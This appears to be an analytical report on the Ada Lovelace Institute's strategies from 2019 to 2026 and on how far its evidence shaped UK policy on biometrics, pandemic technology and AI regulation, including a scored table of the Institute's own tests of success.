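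People who would put extreme risks first argue that a catastrophe on that scale could not be undone. Regulators often learn from accidents, but they might not get the chance to learn from this one. Even a modest probability would then justify extensive preparation, and disagreement among experts would be another reason to prepare, since nobody could rule out the worst case. This argument is a serious problem for an institute that prefers to study AI in use, because nobody can observe the effects of a system that does not exist yet. The argument is also close to the founders' own case for thinking ahead.

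In practice the two sides want many of the same things. Outside evaluation, clear liability and binding rules for the most capable models would help with both present and extreme risks. Dunlop himself cited the potential scale of harm from such models as a reason to make the EU's code binding. Deciding where Ada should put its limited staff time is harder. By 2025 more than a dozen countries had joined the network of institutes for AI safety and security, while far fewer organisations were checking how AI worked in British schools and social care. In its first strategy Ada had said it would avoid issues that similar organisations already covered, and on that basis its choice is reasonable.

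Ada plans to study advanced assistants and agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks for a user with some independence, and their effects on jobs. It began this work before the new strategy came out. In 2025 it worked with AWO, a law firm and consultancy, on the harms that assistants could cause as people come to use them for their finances or mental health. According to Nuffield, the analysis found that current law does not cover these harms, which is probably too sweeping, since consumer and data protection law also applies to AI products. A separate study of UK liability rules found that they did not give people an adequate route to compensation or companies enough reason to manage the risks.

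Both studies are about the law and do not cover how a developer can keep control of an agent that acts on its own, a central concern of people worried about extreme risks.

### Mission, remit and method

The mission has not changed, as Marcus said, but it has not restricted Ada much, because almost any research on AI would fit the aim of making it "work for people and society".

Data governance was at the centre of the first strategy and had its own goal in the second, but none of the four objectives for 2025–28 is about data alone. The environment went from a programme to a single project on climate justice, and then to a passing mention. The institute no longer has a goal of supporting scholarship. Public services and AI regulation now take up more of the remit, and education has moved from a possible programme to a priority.

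Ada has also become more ambitious about rebalancing power. It objected to concentrated benefits in 2019, and in 2021 it wanted to rebalance power mainly through accountability, which left open who should own and develop the technology. In 2025 it set out to examine the "redistribution of power and opportunity" and to develop "alternative political economies for AI". That extends its work to how the economy should be run, where Ada may find it harder to keep the "measured and balanced voice" it claims.

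Ada's methods have changed less. It still relies on surveys, public deliberation, expert groups and policy research. The main difference is in timing. One of the lessons in the 2021 strategy was "Earlier is better", meaning that Ada should step in while policies and technologies were still taking shape. Ada still promises to look ahead, but much of its recent work assesses tools that schools, councils and departments have already begun to use. It revised one of its working principles to match, from wanting its work to be consequential "in the medium and long term" in 2021 to "now and in the future" in 2025.

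## How far its influence on UK policy can be shown

In its first strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that it did not want to be "a talking shop" and promised to measure its effect on the world. A research institute can influence policy in four ways, each harder to prove than the last:

1. Officials or politicians hear its evidence.
2. An official document cites its work.
3. Government or Parliament adopts one of its recommendations.
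4. Its work makes a difference, so that without it the decision would have come later, been weaker or not happened.

Nobody can rerun a decision without the Institute, so evidence that it affected the outcome has to be indirect. The case for influence is stronger if the timing fits, if few others were making the same proposal, or if the people who took the decision credit the Institute. The fact that a proposal was adopted proves little by itself, because a minister may have got the same idea from someone else.

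In its 2021–24 strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute looked for five types of impact: changes in policy and law, in practice, in the capacity of bodies such as regulators, in awareness of a problem, and in attitudes. The institute could raise awareness or shift attitudes without changing any law.

Ada also expects to contribute to change "alongside other actors". This is realistic, since many organisations lobby on any AI policy, but it makes Ada's claims hard to test, because every group that joined a debate can claim some credit for the result.

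### What Ada promised to report

Ada published its first strategy together with its work plan for 2020, and promised an annual impact report and openness about work that had no measurable or positive effect. It planned to assess its impact through surveys, download figures, citations in policy documents, interviews and independent evaluations of pilot projects. The 2021 strategy has no promise of an annual report, only a principle that encourages "open sharing of successes and failures".

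Ada does not appear to have published a separate annual impact report since. The yearly record is in Nuffield's annual reports and the directors' end-of-year reviews, which mostly cover activities and successes. Kind's review of 2022, for example, left out the findings of the evaluation of the racial justice fellowships, although Ada had promised to share that kind of information.

The Nuffield Foundation's figures are limited evidence of Ada's influence. For 2025 it counted 55 mentions in Parliament, four appearances before select committees and responses to 23 inquiries, but these totals cover the foundation and all three of its centres. One of the four appearances was presumably Ada's, before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The totals also measure only whether people heard or mentioned the work.

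### Biometrics

Ada's longest-running work is on biometrics. In 2019 it commissioned what it called the first national survey of attitudes to facial recognition. YouGov questioned 4,109 adults online. Of these, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use of the technology, although about 70% accepted its use in criminal investigations.

Ada then set up a public deliberation, the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Ada planned for 60 members and recruited 50, who met in person and online over a year. They called for stronger laws, an independent body to oversee biometrics, and minimum standards. Fifty people cannot represent the whole country, but they had far more time to think about the question than survey respondents.

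Ada also commissioned the barrister Matthew Ryder to review the law independently. The Ryder Review of 2022 called for new legislation on biometrics and for a suspension of live facial recognition in public until new rules were in place. (Live systems scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist.)

Ministers did not suspend it, but in December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of facial recognition, a step towards Ryder's main proposal. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found that UK law lacked the bans it wanted on harmful uses of AI, and noted that public bodies were already identifying people by their faces in public places (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

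Ada wrote in 2021 that its work had "pre-empted initiatives to ban or regulate" biometrics. Its work was early, but a legal challenge to South Wales Police over facial recognition had begun before the survey. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. That judgment gave ministers a reason to write clearer rules, regardless of Ada's work. Ada helped to build the case for a new law, but its proposals had not become law by September 2026, and there is no good evidence that Ada prompted the consultation.

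### Covid-19

During the first lockdown, Ada and three public engagement organisations brought 28 people together online to discuss contact-tracing apps. The report, *Confidence in a crisis?*, published in August 2020, linked public trust to transparent evidence, independent assessment, clear boundaries and support for vulnerable groups.

Two months earlier, in June, the government had abandoned its first app, which stored contact records centrally, and turned to a system from Apple and Google that kept them on people's phones. The new design put tighter limits on the data, as privacy advocates had wanted. But the first app had also failed to detect many iPhones, which is enough to explain the change.

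For its work on vaccine passports, Ada invited evidence from the public, held public events and asked a group of experts to deliberate at short notice. In *Checkpoints for vaccine passports*, published in May 2021, it set out requirements that governments and developers should meet. England introduced a Covid pass for nightclubs and large events that December and dropped it in January 2022. Because Ada had set conditions for a scheme instead of opposing one outright, neither decision clearly shows whether the government accepted or rejected its advice.

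In its 2021 strategy, Ada called itself a "recognised and trusted voice on pandemic technology globally". It also said it had given evidence to parliamentary committees and been cited in government reports, but it did not name the committees or the reports. Ada can show that it produced advice on the pandemic quickly, but there is little evidence that the advice changed what ministers did.

### From the white paper to a promised bill

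Ada followed its own rule that "earlier is better" in its work on general AI law. In September 2021 the government's Office for AI promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. Ada had convened a panel of experts that year, and in November it published *Regulate to innovate*, with a chapter of recommendations for the white paper.

The white paper came out in March 2023, more than a year late. It relied on existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, without a new law. Ada was able to present its views, but the government did not choose the binding approach Ada favoured.

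In reply, the Ada Lovelace Institute made 18 recommendations to the government and its Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute. It grouped them under three tests: coverage (protecting people in every part of the economy), capability (giving regulators enough money and power) and urgency (acting before it was too late). According to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute had found that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, leaving it unclear who would check how organisations used AI there.

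In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. This was much narrower than Ada's position, but closer to it than anything in the white paper. Labour had already made the promise in its manifesto, and many groups were asking for something similar.

By October 2025 Ada was unhappy with both the delay to the bill and the plan for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing with Michael Birtwistle, Ada's associate director for law and policy. Birtwistle expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The government had also turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, and he complained that it had narrowed the institute's scope and dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda.

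Data law had moved further from what Ada wanted. Birtwistle said that the Data (Use and Access) Act made it easier for organisations to take automated decisions about people without their consent. A legal analysis Ada commissioned from AWO found that people harmed by such decisions would rarely get redress, because the process was expensive and they would probably lose.

Ada's surveys had more success, at least in getting attention. Birtwistle told the committee that regulation would make 72% of people more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points in two years. By regulation, respondents meant such things as having someone other than the developer decide whether AI was safe, and powers to remove unsafe products. About 88% wanted regulators rather than private companies to have the power to stop harm. In another survey, due out in late 2025, people put fairness, safety and social benefit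 ahead of economic gains and the speed of innovation.

The committee's chair asked Birtwistle to make sure its special adviser had all the polling. Later in the hearing another witness, the broadcaster and doctor Kevin Fong, repeated the 72% figure but seemed to attribute it to a study by the Oxford Internet Institute. Counting citations would miss this kind of influence.

### Would binding rules slow AI down?

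Ministers have good reasons to hesitate over a new AI law. Laws on data protection, equality and human rights already apply to AI, and a government witness argued in evidence published by the UK Parliament that legal responsibilities do not change with the type of technology. The largest AI developers could afford new duties more easily than small British firms. If companies delayed or withheld products in Britain, patients and pupils would lose any benefits those products offered. A detailed law might also be out of date within a few years.

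Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked Birtwistle whether to regulate in uncertainty or wait and risk "missing the boat". Birtwistle replied that many risks of AI were already well understood, and that Parliament did not have to choose between no rules and a heavy rulebook. He said it could start with requirements it would need in any case, such as transparency from the largest companies. It could pass a framework law and leave the standards for later, as it had done for automated vehicles. It could also give the government reserve powers to take products off the market, without requiring approval for every product first.

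This is a good answer to people who fear heavy regulation, but it didn't include an estimate of what even a light law would cost. Birtwistle also argued that the public's low trust in AI was at odds with the government's ambitions for adoption. That is plausible, but people often use products they distrust, and ministers cannot learn from a survey about comfort how many more people would use AI if it were regulated.

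### Ada's evidence and the Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Much of this resembles Birtwistle's evidence from the year before.

The closest match is on responsibility. Birtwistle had said that the law should put duties on companies "further up the value chain", because bias in a large model spreads into every product built on it and the organisations using those products cannot audit the model. The committee likewise concluded that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and thought responsibility should lie with "those who are best able" to prevent harm.

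But Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, had raised the problem at the hearing before Birtwistle spoke about it. She had already discussed it informally with other experts, and she compared AI companies to Ford, whose owners might know nothing about engineering but still profited from the engine. Ada may have given her a better argument for a view she already held.

Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, quotes a similar remark by Birtwistle about a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, that the developers and deployers were "the only actors that could have changed the outcome". Breese published this in October, three weeks after the committee's report, so the remark came too late to influence it.

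Other recommendations also have several possible origins. Birtwistle had suggested learning from the EU's risk-based rules, and the committee proposed heavier duties for riskier systems. But the committee also named the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for companies' duties. Birtwistle had criticised systems that try to read people's emotions, even accurate ones, and the committee wanted to ban the use of AI for "emotional inference", which the EU already restricts. The committee's proposal to ban very powerful systems that could escape human control went well beyond the themes of Birtwistle's evidence.

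The committee had plenty of other advice. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten oral evidence sessions and had a specialist in law and AI ethics, Karen Yeung, as its adviser. Privacy International was another organisation that gave both written and oral evidence and campaigned for regulation, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee's summary and introduction do not credit any of its recommendations to a particular organisation.

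The committee heard evidence from the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked it for more, and recommended much of what it wanted. But the government does not have to follow the recommendations, and nothing in the hearing or the committee's account of its inquiry suggests that they would have been different without the institute.

### The AI bill in December 2026

The government had until 14 November to respond to the committee. It had not responded by 1 December, when ten campaigners and researchers published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to bring in a bill. Ada agrees with much of the letter but did not sign it.

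The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 30 November Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. The government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safeguards, and it puts that agreement ahead of a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

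Burnham's statement drew on other advice. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The MP Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham that day, thought many of the statement's principles had appeared in a recent committee report on AI safety (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Loss of control is also not one of Ada's main subjects.

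### Ada's own tests of success

In its 2021–24 strategy, Ada listed signs that would show it had met each goal. The table gives scores for the signs most relevant to UK policy.

| Ada's test | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK rules on AI include audits, independent oversight and impact assessment | The Joint Committee proposed a regulator and new duties, but there is no AI bill | Not met |
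| Public bodies adopt good practice in audit and impact assessment | Ada designed a procedure for one NHS platform, with no sign of general adoption | Unproven |
| Regulators become better able to deal with AI | Birtwistle said in 2025 that they lacked money and powers | Mostly not met |
| AI regulation at home and abroad makes companies accountable | The EU has a general AI law and the UK does not | Met only abroad |
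| Policymakers give priority to AI's unequal effects | Prominent in the committee's report, less so in the government's plans for growth | Partly met |
| Public engagement becomes an accepted part of AI policy | The committee sought Ada's polling and proposed a public consultation on bans | Partly met |
| Policymakers discuss new ways to govern data | The government's AI Council published a report on them with Ada | Met |
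| New technologies get critical attention before the mainstream debate | Ada was early on facial recognition and late on foundation models | Mixed |

The scores are judgements, because Ada set no starting points, target figures or dates. The test Ada passed most clearly was also the easiest, since it required only discussion. Most of the tests describe the state of the world rather than Ada's part in it. Ada would get no credit here for excellent advice that ministers ignored, but the EU's law counts in its favour however little Ada contributed to it.
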